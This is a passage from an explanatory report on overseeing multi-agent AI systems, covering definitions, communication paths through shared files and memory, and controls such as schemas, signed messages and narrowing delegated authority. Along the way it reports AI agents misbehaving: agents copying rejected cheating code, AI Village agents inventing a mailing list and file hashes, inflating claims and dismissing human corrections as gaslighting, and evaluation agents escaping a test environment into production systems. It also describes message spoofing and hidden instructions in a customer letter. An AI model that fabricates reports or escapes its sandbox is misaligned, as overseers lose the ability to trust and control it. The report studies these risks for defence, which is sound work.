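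The number of agents also depends on how a company classifies them. IMDA points out that a supervisor can call another agent as a tool, so one company's inventory might list a supervisor and four specialists as five agents, while another company lists the same software as one agent with four tools. The number also changes during a task when agents create temporary workers. Reid and colleagues argue that each new agent should generally receive only a subset of its parent's permissions, and that someone must govern it until it ends. A company that treats these workers as part of their parent may neither restrict their permissions nor govern them until they end.

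A link exists if changing one agent's output would change what another agent is likely to do. Put more exactly, agent A has a link to agent B if there are two outputs, a and a′, that A could produce, and some behaviour b of agent B, such that

P(b | a) ≠ P(b | a′)

where P(b | a) is the probability that B does b when A produces a and everything else stays the same. The last condition matters. Two copies of an agent may both start rejecting claims on the same morning because the insurer changed the instructions for both. Their behaviour is then correlated, but neither has influenced the other.

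A joint task is a stricter condition, and it differs from shared state, which is data that several agents can read or change. The insurer's three agents have both, because they handle the same claim and use the same case file. Two employees' assistants may share a calendar without a common purpose. Agents in a pipeline that passes only messages can work on one task without sharing a file. Shared state doesn't always link agents, since two agents that only read the same policy handbook cannot affect each other through it.

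Autonomy depends partly on human involvement, for which IMDA distinguishes several levels, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. It also depends on the instructions, since an agent that must follow a detailed procedure has fewer decisions to make than one told to use its own judgment. A demanding threshold might count only agents that decide when to hand over work and to whom. IMDA uses autonomy in roughly this way when assessing how complex a system is. Its example of a simpler system is a single agent carrying out a sequence of steps, and its more complex example is a group of agents that decide collectively or hand off work on their own. However, this threshold would exclude agents with little autonomy, which can still pass on errors. For example, the insurer could fix every handoff in advance and still lose the customer's warning that the plumber had not confirmed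 the cost.

How strongly one agent influences another depends on what it sends as well as on whether the two are linked. Suppose the assessment agent approves 60% of a set of test claims. The approval rate rises to 62% when the intake agent adds the note "customer is upset", and to 90% when the note is "already verified". A rule that counted only influence of 10 percentage points or more would count the second note but not the first, although both travel between the same agents by the same route.

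How much agents influence each other also depends on the task. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread readily on one programming problem and not at all on another. A tester who had used only the second problem might have concluded that reading a teammate's code had no influence. Any rule that permanently exempts a system based on a statistical measure of mutual influence has this weakness, because the agents may later receive inputs that the tester never tried.

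The remaining property is whether a link crosses an organisational boundary. Reid and colleagues use the boundary to sort deployments into three tiers, according to how much governance the agents share, but they don't require a multi-agent system to cross one. IMDA takes a similar view and warns that crossing a boundary makes outcomes harder to test and predict, especially when an organisation can't inspect the other system. That is a good reason to ask about boundaries, but systems without them shouldn't be ignored, since the insurer's overpayment involved only its own agents.

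### Six cases

The table applies these six properties to some common arrangements. "Varies" means that the arrangement alone does not settle the answer.

| Case | Two or more agents | Link | Joint task or shared state | Autonomy | Strength of influence | Crosses an organisational boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of an agent with no contact | Yes | No | Neither | Varies | None | No |
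| An orchestrator with temporary workers | Yes, while the workers run | Yes | Joint task, often shared files | Often high | Usually strong | Usually not |
| Two agents editing one document for different people | Yes | Yes, through the document | Shared state, perhaps no joint task | Varies | Depends on whether one uses the other's edits | Sometimes |
| A router that hands over to one specialist | Only if the router is itself an agent | Yes, one way | Joint task | Usually low | Strong at the handover, then none | Usually not |
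| A company chatbot met by a customer's own agent | Yes | Yes | Sometimes a joint task | Usually low for the chatbot, often high for the customer's agent | Varies during the conversation | Yes |
| Two pricing agents in one market | Yes | Yes, if either responds to the other's prices | No joint task, but visible prices | Varies | Can be strong | Usually |

The orchestrator with temporary workers is the clearest case. Reid and colleagues would count it because the agents have links, IMDA because it fits the supervisor pattern, and NIST because the agents cooperate. But even this case might not meet Sycara's condition that nothing controls the whole system.

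None of the three would count two copies that have no contact. That seems right if the aim is to oversee communication paths, because there are none. But copies share any flaw in their design, so they can still cause a problem as a group. If a thousand copies of the intake agent misread the same date format, a good test of one copy might help, but a record of their messages would not. The copies could also crowd onto the same resource, as the agents did in the experiment with groups of nine. Copies that start with no contact can also become linked later, for example if one writes notes into a customer database and the other reads them.

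Two AI assistants can be linked without sharing a task. For example, one employee might ask an assistant to shorten a contract summary, and a colleague's assistant might then use that summary to answer a question about a clause the first assistant removed. The first agent has changed the information the second relies on, so the lowest threshold applies. Whether the agents were "working in concert" depends on what their users were trying to do. If the users had separate purposes, NIST's description fits poorly, even though the first agent's edit led to a wrong answer for the second user.

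Whether a system with a router is multi-agent depends on what counts as an agent. A router that reads a query once, chooses a specialist and stops has no loop, so it is not an agent as Reid and colleagues use the word, and the specialist is the only agent in the system. If the router can check how the specialist is doing and try another one, the system has two agents. The customer may see no difference. Because the router typically passes on the entire context, a system with a router can carry less multi-agent risk, despite its obvious handoff, than two assistants that nobody thought of as connected.

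A customer's agent that writes to a company's chatbot might be cooperating with it in NIST's sense while they arrange an appointment, but probably isn't once they move on to a disputed refund. It would be odd for the pair to stop being a multi-agent system halfway through a conversation. The company also may not know that the customer is using an agent. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* describes most AI agents as "virtually invisible" and suggests giving them unique identifiers, similar to the systems that track ships. Without something like this, the company can't reliably tell how many of today's conversations were between two agents.

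The definitions differ most on the pricing agents. These agents affect each other if either adjusts its prices in response to the other's, so they meet the lowest threshold. They also meet Shoham and Leyton-Brown's definition, because they have different interests. IMDA lists them as a multi-agent risk, but they fit none of its three design patterns. A test based on cooperation would exclude them at first, because their owners compete. If the agents then settled on a high price, they would arguably have begun to cooperate, but customers would already be paying more. A rule meant to prevent collusion therefore has to apply before the agents cooperate.

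### What the label would trigger

These disagreements matter less than they might because the multi-agent label currently carries few duties. Reid and colleagues do not make policy recommendations or prescribe particular controls. Under their definition, an organisation that finds a link would then ask which boundary it crosses, what could go wrong and which of several possible controls is worth the cost. IMDA's guidance is not binding. It treats system complexity as one factor in the likelihood of harm, along with others such as task difficulty and access to external systems. For complex systems, it suggests taint tracing, which means mapping all the workflows to see how untrusted data could move through them.

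NIST's guidance may eventually be more specific. NIST plans to publish control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of technology. An overlay can select or modify controls, add guidance or set values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue includes least privilege, which limits each user or program to the access it needs. An overlay for agents could explain how to apply that limit when one agent delegates a task to another. But NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays, so an organisation would not take on a duty just because its system met NIST's description of a multi-agent system.

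NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), or COSIS, still lists single-agent and multi-agent use as separate cases, next to entries for chat assistants, predictive systems and developers. The project has not yet published an overlay for agents. It was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, until 20 October 2026, and was renamed because an executive order issued that September instructed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not limit the overlays to unusually powerful systems.

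When NIST updated the project's page in October, it listed a concept paper from August 2025 and a January 2026 annotated outline on predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to cover both kinds of agent system in the last of five volumes and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The boundary between the two kinds may therefore matter less than their separate use cases suggest. Some relevant controls may not depend on the boundary at all. For example, NIST was considering a control for predictive AI on exchanging information between systems, which an organisation could apply to a pair of agents without first deciding whether they cooperate.

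The European Union's AI Act doesn't clearly distinguish multi-agent systems from single-agent ones either. Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its autonomy and its ability to infer outputs from inputs, not by how many agents it contains. The high-risk category depends largely on intended use, so an insurer that uses AI to set individual life insurance premiums would have to consider whether its system is high-risk regardless of the number of agents. Maartje Nugteren, a policy fellow at Mila, has studied how to apply the Act to multi-agent systems.

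If regulators attached duties to the label, each threshold would suit a different duty. A count of agents could trigger a duty to keep a list of them, with a named person responsible for each. This would help with what IMDA calls agent sprawl, where an organisation creates agents faster than it can keep track of them. A link between agents could trigger a duty to record what passes along it. A joint task would justify testing the agents together, since they produce a common result. High autonomy might call for human approval at certain steps, and strong influence might call for measuring that influence again whenever an agent changes. A link to another organisation's agent could require an agreement with that organisation about records and incidents, although this is impossible if the organisation is unknown.

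NIST's narrower wording may be reasonable for its purpose because it matches the threshold to the duty. An organisation can apply security controls to agents it has chosen to run together, but not to a competitor's pricing agent. It can treat a hostile message from a customer's agent as an external threat to its own single agent. The wording becomes a problem if lawmakers use it in a rule about collusion or accidents between agents run by unrelated parties.

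### A low threshold or a high one

If the threshold for calling a system multi-agent were low, nearly every large deployment would qualify. A company whose employees use AI assistants on the same documents would have a multi-agent system, as would a programmer whose coding tool starts two worker agents that return results to it. If the label required a safety assessment of the whole system, companies would spend much of their effort assessing harmless connections, and regulators would receive reports they had no time to read. Some companies would probably write one general assessment and reuse it for every system.

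A high threshold saves this work but leaves out many interactions that nobody planned. Designers usually know which agents they have set up to cooperate and can test them together before launch. They are much less likely to have tested an assistant that edits a colleague's document, a customer's agent they didn't expect, or a competitor whose prices respond to theirs. A threshold based on cooperation therefore covers the systems whose owners are most likely to be paying attention already. It also invites argument about intentions, because an owner could say that two agents just happened to use the same file.

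Heavy duties could also encourage worse designs, whichever threshold triggers them. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises organisations to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent. If the insurer had to pay for an expensive assessment as soon as it had two connected agents, it could avoid the cost by merging its records agent and its mail agent. The merged agent would hold both permissions, with no handoff where a leak could be stopped. A duty that depended on the combination of permissions, however many agents held them, would still apply after the merger.

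A sensible compromise would be to apply the low threshold to light duties, such as keeping records, and base more demanding ones on what could go wrong. Dayos, a business automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, scaled its oversight this way when it replaced its system for handling internal IT requests with an agent. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, but not by how many agents were involved. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

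The insurer could apply the same questions to its links. The link from the intake agent to the assessment agent deserves testing because it affects payments, while a link between two assistants that plan the office lunch does not. But scoring actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up across many small steps. Each price change by a pricing agent is minor and easy to reverse, so a review based on severity and reversibility would probably approve every one, even if together they kept prices high for a year. For pricing agents, the insurer would have to assess the pattern over time as well as each change.

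Even simple record-keeping can become unmanageable if an overseer has to do it separately for every pair of agents. If 200 employees each have an assistant that can read and change the same company calendar, there are 19,900 pairs of agents that could affect one another. Because they all do so through the calendar, a single log of which agent wrote each entry and which agents later read it could cover every pair.

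## What counts as a communication path when agents share state?

A shared calendar is a communication path because an agent that reads an entry may act on it, even though the entry has no addressee. Some paths are much harder to see than others. A changed file has a sender, a receiver and a time, in a sense, just as a message does, but often nobody records them.

### From messages to traces

Direct messages are the most visible kind of path. When the imaginary insurer's assessment agent approves a payment, it messages only the payment agent, and a message log will show this.

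Delegated tasks are a little harder to follow. The request is a message, but the agent that receives it may pass part of the work to another agent, so the original request doesn't show who did what. The result also goes back to the agent that made the request, so delegation is a path in both directions.

A tool call can reach another agent without the caller's log showing it. Suppose the assessment agent gets fraud scores from an outside supplier's tool. If the supplier replaces the formula behind the tool with an agent, the insurer's log will still show a claim number going out and a score coming back.

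Information saved in shared memory or files is not addressed to anyone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works for a whole research group. It learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished plans, even though the two users never exchanged a message.

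The least visible paths run through changes to a shared environment, such as a codebase or a calendar. For example, one assistant books a meeting room, and another finds it taken and moves its own user's meeting. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Ants do it when they follow chemical trails left by other ants, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as equivalents for language models. Some designers rely on it. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), testing agents file reports of problems, other agents propose code fixes, and a manager agent steers the work through a shared board. Prices can link agents in a similar way, though markets raise separate oversight problems.

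Reid and colleagues use the term "substrate" for the medium that makes a communication path possible, such as a network or a file system. An operator who lists only messages will miss most of the paths the substrate makes possible.

### Agents that find a path by themselves

Agents can use a shared store without knowing that they share it. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents a short arithmetic task each and a shared store for intermediate results, which each agent's prompt presented as its own workspace. Two of the tasks each required the other's result. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34), another had to add up the digits of 659838 (39), and both had to report the product, 1,326. Neither had the other's number, and no prompt mentioned other agents.

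In that run, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each of the two agents saved its own half and looked at the store again. Each found an entry it hadn't written, read it and submitted the right answer. With a shared store, both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol. With private stores that looked the same to the agents as the shared one, they succeeded in none of 50 runs in either version of the experiment. Only the sharing had changed, so the experiment clearly shows that the shared store was a communication path.

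Whether agents used the path depended on the wording of the prompt and on the model. When the instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs, compared with 1 of 50 without those words. In the original version of the experiment, agents read another agent's entry in all 40 valid runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, but in only 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 50 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of this difference came from whether the agents wrote anything down. Once another agent's entry was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 runs. An operator could therefore open a path by switching models or editing one line of a prompt, without changing any agent's permissions.

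The experiment was partly a response to a July 2026 incident in which agents found one another through a shared software cache, even though OpenAI meant to keep their test environments separate.

### The contact list that never existed

A well-known case of a false belief spreading through shared state comes from the AI Village, a public project in which AI Digest gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a group chat. In May 2025, four agents began working towards their chosen goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park.

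While four AI agents were promoting a story called "RESONANCE", OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. No list existed, and Sonnet took the request as an instruction to create a file, so it made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them repeatedly that the file had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to "rebuild" the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version included three venues, and o3 later added some local media outlets.

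AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, adds that o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. A model wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. The search cost each agent more than eight hours, according to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

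It is less clear which path spread the belief. Reid and colleagues, who retell the case, argue that every agent that came across the file took its existence as proof, and that the shared file system spread the belief "with no message ever being sent". AI Digest's own account doesn't support the claim that no message was sent, because o3 told Sonnet to look for the list, and the agents had a group chat throughout. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement" among the agents. AI Digest also says the other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and write them into their memories. When the agents believed they had lost some sign-ups, one of the organisers gave them a similar explanation, that one agent had probably hallucinated the loss and then all of them had recorded it.

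So the belief had at least three paths: the chat, the file and the agents' memories. Plausibly, the chat spread the claim, the file seemed to confirm it, and the memories brought it back at the start of each session. But nobody reran the episode without the file, so we can't tell how much difference the file made.

The file was also empty, so a check of its contents would have missed the false claim in its name. To know what agents can learn from a shared folder, an overseer has to check the file names too, since an agent may see them without opening anything.

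These models were from early 2025, and Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, released later that year, had not invented resources the way o3 did. Tekofsky also describes the Village as an existence proof, not a controlled experiment, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Memory that outlasts the task

Unlike most messages, a saved note can matter long after the task ends, and can affect agents built after it was written. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) calls such memory "heritable". It must last long enough for an agent to reload it, influence what that agent does, and be able to reach future agents, sessions or versions of the system.

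Suppose the insurer's intake agent writes in a shared notebook that one plumbing firm's estimates are always accurate. A year later, the insurer replaces the agent with one that runs on a different model. If the new agent loads the notebook, it inherits this claim, and perhaps nobody remembers where it came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which agents passed goals through saved state to later agents, including some that ran on different models.

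Notes also tend to preserve conclusions better than the reasons for doubting them, much as the insurer's 4,000 dollars remained when the customer's warning was lost. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how this happens in the AI Village. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it, and the next session starts from the summary.

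In one project, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and received a polite, probably automated rejection. They recorded the rejection as "social proof" that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

Another episode suggests that memory can make later correction harder. Some Village agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated, and treated it as gaslighting when people told them it didn't exist. An agent later wrote a history of the Village which said, with apparent approval, that they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". New agents that read this history may learn to distrust human corrections.

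However, many records go unread. Kozobarich found that Village agents wrote onboarding guides and lessons-learned documents that later agents never opened. So it matters whether the software loads a record automatically, as it does with each agent's memory file, or leaves the agent to look for it.

Cuadros and colleagues argue that the main question about shared memory is who or what decides which entries last. They describe four arrangements:

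- everything an agent saves stays, which they call ungoverned persistence;
- software keeps the entries that pass a test or score well on some measure;
- people write principles, and software applies them;
- a person or a formal review process approves each entry.

They don't rank these. Tests work well for things that are easy to measure, while human approval is slow and depends on the approver's judgment. They also recommend keeping four layers of memory apart, because mistakes can do more harm in some layers than in others. At the insurer, the first layer would hold an agent's private working habits and the second would hold lessons for all agents. Closed claims would go into an archive, and open case files would be temporary project memory. The shared lessons need the strictest review because every agent may act on them.

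The evidence comes from one working system, with 12 recorded events and 8 approved principles. Before the system had a review process, three false entries stayed in memory until an audit found them. When the operator added a new agent, it could read the shared events and principles that earlier agents had built up, but its private memory remained separate. Even after review was introduced, an agent fabricated an analysis of a source it hadn't read, and the operator turned that failure into a new rule about abstaining. The case shows how influence can reach a later agent, but without a comparison we can't tell whether reviewed memory works better.

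Their advice to keep rejected entries available for inspection also carries a risk. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating code from a shared file even after a reviewer had rejected the code. Rejected entries are useful to auditors but should probably be kept somewhere the agents don't read.

### Agents that behave alike without a path

Agents that act alike haven't necessarily influenced each other. In the run described earlier from the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, the other two agents each had to find the eighth term of a different number sequence. Both looked at the store while it was empty. Then, five seconds apart, each saved its answer under the name "eighth_term". The second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52.

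Agents can choose the same name without coordinating. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and two copies of one model assign the same probabilities to the same text. Copies with similar instructions and tasks will therefore often make the same choice. Different models' choices can also overlap, since developers train them on similar data.

Similarity between agents can even help them cooperate. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite work by Hayler and colleagues (2026), who had agents play simple games with partners they had never met. Leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models.

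This matters for oversight because a shared model can be mistaken for a communication path. If the insurer's intake and assessment agents both misread the same policy term, an investigator might conclude that one misled the other. To check, the insurer could rerun the claim with the connection between them removed. If both agents still make the mistake, overseeing the connection won't help. A simple count of agents reading one another's entries can also mislead, because it would include accidents as coordination. For example, it would include the case where the agent that had saved 52 later read back 77, noticed that it was wrong and submitted 52 anyway.

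The collision also shows a drawback of stores that let agents overwrite one another. Meiklejohn connects this to the CALM theorem from distributed computing, which holds that programs can reach a consistent result without coordinating if they only add information, but can't guarantee one if they retract it. Nobody has formally applied the theorem to language-model agents. In practice, though, an overseer can still see the 52 if the store only adds entries.

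### Drawing the map

An operator can find most paths in five steps:

1. List the agents, including temporary workers, outside agents and any that will start later.
2. List every place each agent can write to, such as a message channel, a file, a database or a calendar.
3. For each place, list every agent that can read it, or can see the names of what is in it.
4. Draw an arrow from each writer to each reader.
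5. Follow the arrows to find indirect routes.

It is also worth noting each agent's base model, since the arrows don't show that kind of likeness.

The insurer now has five agents: intake, assessment, payment, records and mail. A drawing of the intended workflow would probably have three arrows, from intake to assessment, from assessment to payment, and from records to mail. The second and third steps give a longer list of communication paths.

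| Place | Who can write to it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Case file | Intake, assessment, payment | Intake, assessment, payment, records |
| Approval messages | Assessment | Payment |
| Letter requests | Records | Mail |
| Outgoing letters | Mail | Customers and their agents |
| Claims inbox | Customers and their agents | Intake |

Among the insurer's own agents, the case file alone produces nine arrows, because each of its three writers can affect the other two and the records agent. The letter requests add a tenth. The approval messages add a second route from assessment to payment but no new arrow, so even if those messages were blocked, assessment could still affect payment through the case file.

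For a larger system, the operator can do this count with matrices:

A = WR

W has a row for each agent and a column for each place, with a 1 wherever the agent can write. R has a row for each place and a column for each agent, with a 1 wherever the agent can read. All other entries in both are 0. Each entry in A is the number of places through which one agent can directly affect another. The entry for assessment to payment is 2. The entries in A² count the two-step routes.

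The fifth step reveals three indirect routes, because anything that the intake, assessment or payment agent writes in the case file can reach the mail agent through the records agent. Thirteen of the twenty ordered pairs now have a route. The other seven appear to have none, because nobody inside the company reads what the mail agent writes.

But a customer's agent might answer one of its letters. The reply goes to the claims inbox and the intake agent copies it into the case file, completing a loop through which every agent can affect every other. The same map shows the leak discussed earlier as a route from a fraudster's claim document through intake, the case file, records and mail to an outside address.

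Some communication paths include people. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants connected only by their users, who exchange ordinary files and ask the assistants to read them. The insurer could add people to the map as readers and writers, at least where they regularly carry documents from one agent to another.

The insurer needs to map paths from both permissions and logs before it decides which ones to check. Permissions show which paths are possible, but some of those may never carry anything, so the insurer also needs logs to see which paths agents have used. Logs alone can miss a path that opens later. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can add channels while they run, for example by following a link from another agent, so even a careful map goes out of date.

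### How the number of paths grows

Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and n agents form n(n − 1)/2. The table shows how an orchestrator and a shared store change the count in systems of other sizes.

| Agents, including the orchestrator | Possible pairs | Direct links through an orchestrator | Pairs connected by a shared store | Connections to the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
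| 20 | 190 | 19 | 190 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,950 | 100 |

In the largest system, the orchestrator's 99 links are few enough to watch. Workers can affect one another only through the orchestrator, which may detect a problem. A shared folder lets 4,851 pairs of workers affect each other without going through it. An operator who adds the folder for convenience may not think of it as a change to the system's structure.

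Dividing the store greatly reduces the number of communication paths. If 100 agents work in twenty groups of five, and each group has its own folder, only 200 pairs of agents share a folder. This holds as long as no agent belongs to two groups. An agent that can read one folder and write to another connects them, and the map should show that connection.

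## What can be checked or enforced on the path between agents?

Once the imaginary insurer has mapped its communication paths, it can decide what to control on each one. It can check a message's form, who sent it, whether the sender had the authority to make the request, where the information came from, and where it may go. It can also limit how fast messages move along a path, keep a record of them, or shut the path off.

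These controls can sit in four places. Software around an agent can check what the agent sends and receives, but an attacker who takes over that software can turn the check off. A gateway is a separate program that messages between agents must pass through. It keeps working when an agent goes wrong, but it can't check anything sent by another route. A protocol, or shared set of rules for exchanging messages, can require certain fields and steps if the software at both ends follows it. A shared store, such as the insurer's case file, can control who reads and writes each entry.

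### What the protocols cover

The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) provides some of these controls between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides some between agents and tools. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A's four basic objects: an agent card, which lists what an agent can do and how to reach it; a task, which is the unit of work; a message; and an artifact, which is what the task produces.

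Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, classified nine protocols, including these two, by what an agent connects to, what kind of data it exchanges, whether the protocol keeps track of a session, how agents find each other and how flexible the message format is. All seven agent-to-agent protocols can carry structured data as well as text. But across all nine, Sander and colleagues found a "widespread absence of privacy safeguards, compliance checks, and policy enforcement mechanisms".

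This is a general observation, not a count of features, because they left authentication and security for future work. They also selected their protocols in mid-2025. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and MCP had a major revision that July, so both protocols now offer more than they did in mid-2025.

### Checking the form of a handoff

For a structured handoff, the operator writes a schema that lists the fields a message must have and the values each field may take. The sending agent fills in the fields. A program in the gateway or in the receiving agent's software then checks the message against the schema and either delivers it or returns it with the name of the field that failed.

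Suppose the insurer's burst-pipe claim arrives again, now with controls in place. The customer still writes that repairs will cost perhaps 4,000 dollars, and the intake agent sends this to the assessment agent:

```json
{
  "message_id": "m-301",
  "task_id": "t-88",
  "from": "intake",
  "to": "assessment",
  "claim_id": "C-2041",
  "policy_number": "P-5580",
  "incident_date": "2026-11-03",
  "repair_cost": 4000,
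  "cost_status": null,
  "evidence": ["letter-1"]
}
```

The schema requires `cost_status` to be "confirmed" or "estimated", so the gateway returns the message. The intake agent rereads the letter and resends the message with "estimated", so it now shows that the customer was unsure of the cost. A second rule forbids payment on an estimate, so the insurer asks the customer for the plumber's bill.

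Reid and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company chatbot asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney. When the request is plain text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. When the request is a form, the agent finds that the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty and asks for the missing details.

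Since July 2026, MCP has allowed conditions in tool schemas (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the insurer could require a reference to a bill whenever a cost is "confirmed". Structured data is optional in A2A messages, and the insurer has to define the fields itself. Two of the nine protocols in the taxonomy, Agora and ANP, let agents negotiate a new format while they run. That suits open-ended work, but an overseer has no fixed schema to check messages against until the agents have agreed on one.

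A schema can't verify that a value is true, and it has little effect if it includes a free-text "notes" field. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest adding checks for implausible content, using either fixed rules or another model as a judge. A fixed rule could stop a $400,000 repair to a kitchen pipe, but it would miss a false figure of $4,000 because that amount is ordinary.

### Checking who sent it

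A well-formed message may still come from an impostor. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (ASI07) in its list of the ten most critical security risks for AI agents.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarise the risk, ASI07, as "Spoofed inter-agent messages misdirected entire clusters" in OWASP's launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They write that the ten risks "are not theoretical" and name a real incident for six of them, but not for ASI07.

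Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes the entry in more detail. Agents often exchange plans and results without any check on who sent a message or whether it was altered, so an attacker can forge messages, change them in transit or resend old ones. In the example given, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents accept it and send it instructions. The entry attributes this to a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation" (checking that a message makes sense). Sotiropoulos recommends that agents sign their messages and that both sides prove their identity.

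At the insurer, the assessment agent's software would use a secret key to compute a signature from the text of an approval. The payment agent's software would check the signature with a matching public key. If anyone had changed the amount from 400 to 4,000, the check would fail. An exact copy of an old approval would still have a valid signature, so the software must also refuse any message number it has already processed.

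An early version of A2A, the protocol Google developed, required servers to authenticate every request. Version 1.0 also specifies how to sign an agent card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the publisher first puts the card's contents into a standard order, because the same facts in a different order would produce a different signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it, but not whether that owner should be trusted.

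MCP's rules on identity are looser. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog recommends that client software identify itself on each request, but the name is self-reported. It helps with record-keeping but proves nothing about identity unless the operator also uses MCP's separate authorisation system.

None of these checks covers what a message means. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) argues that a protocol should preserve a message's meaning and context as well as deliver it reliably. If a hidden instruction in a customer's letter misleads the intake agent, the agent's next message will still have a valid signature.

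### Narrowing authority at each delegation

An agent whose identity has been verified may still not be entitled to make a request. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a chain in which agent A receives a digital permission, or token, and passes part of its work to B, which passes part of that to C. According to the article, B and C usually either reuse A's token, which allows them to do too much, or have no token, so nobody can trace their authority. The article's author, who is developing a protocol to solve this problem, argues that each agent should receive fewer permissions than the one that delegated to it.

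Suppose the plumber's paperwork arrives and the intake agent changes the status of the 4,000 to "confirmed". The insurer's policy software now gives the assessment agent authority to have that sum paid on this claim. The assessment agent confuses the amount to pay with the most that the policy covers, and asks the payment agent for too much:

| Field | Authority for this task | What the assessment agent requests |
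|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay | Pay |
| Claims | C-2041 | Every open claim on policy P-5580 |
| Maximum | 4,000 dollars | 10,000 dollars |
| Expires | In one hour | At the end of the month |

The gateway allows a delegation only if

C′ ⊆ C, m′ ≤ m and t′ ≤ t

where C is the set of claims covered, m the maximum amount and t the expiry time, and the marks (′) show the requested values. This request fails all three tests, so the gateway refuses it. The assessment agent then asks for 4,000 dollars on claim C-2041 within the hour, and the gateway accepts.

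The payment agent's software should check the authority again just before it sends the money, because a fraud investigator, for example, may have frozen the claim in the meantime. Reid and colleagues recommend a new check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. They add that withdrawing a permission during a long task has to interrupt the agents that rely on it.

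A2A supports part of this process. An agent that lacks authority can pause its task and ask for it. If the agent that receives the request is working for another agent, it can also pause and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. Ghumare advises sending any resulting credential through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent with the messages.

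According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. But it forbids agents from treating the pause itself as permission or assuming that one approval covers later messages in the same task.

A2A messages also have no standard field for the requested operation. The receiving agent has to work it out from the content, which may be a sentence such as "please settle this one". A gateway that applies rules by operation therefore has no name to check against them. MCP requests, by contrast, include the tool's name.

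AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents, suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions, to prevent abuse. Nobody has registered this extension yet. AGNTCY's identity service can enforce rules about which tools an agent may use and which uses need approval, but it doesn't yet issue permissions limited to a single task.

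AGNTCY supports its case with an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents broke out of their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY argues that tying authority to an agent instead of a task leaves systems open to such breaches. However, those agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Narrower permissions limit what an agent can do with its credentials, but wouldn't necessarily stop it from exploiting a flaw.

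### Recording where data came from and limiting where it goes

Messages have senders, but an agent that reads a case file may not know who wrote an entry or why. The store can attach that information when an agent writes. The insurer's entry for the repair cost might read "4,000; written by intake; source: letter-1; not verified". If the assessment agent calculates a payout from this entry, the store marks the payout "not verified" as well. It's safer for the store to write these tags than for the agents to write them, because an agent that invents a figure may also invent its source.

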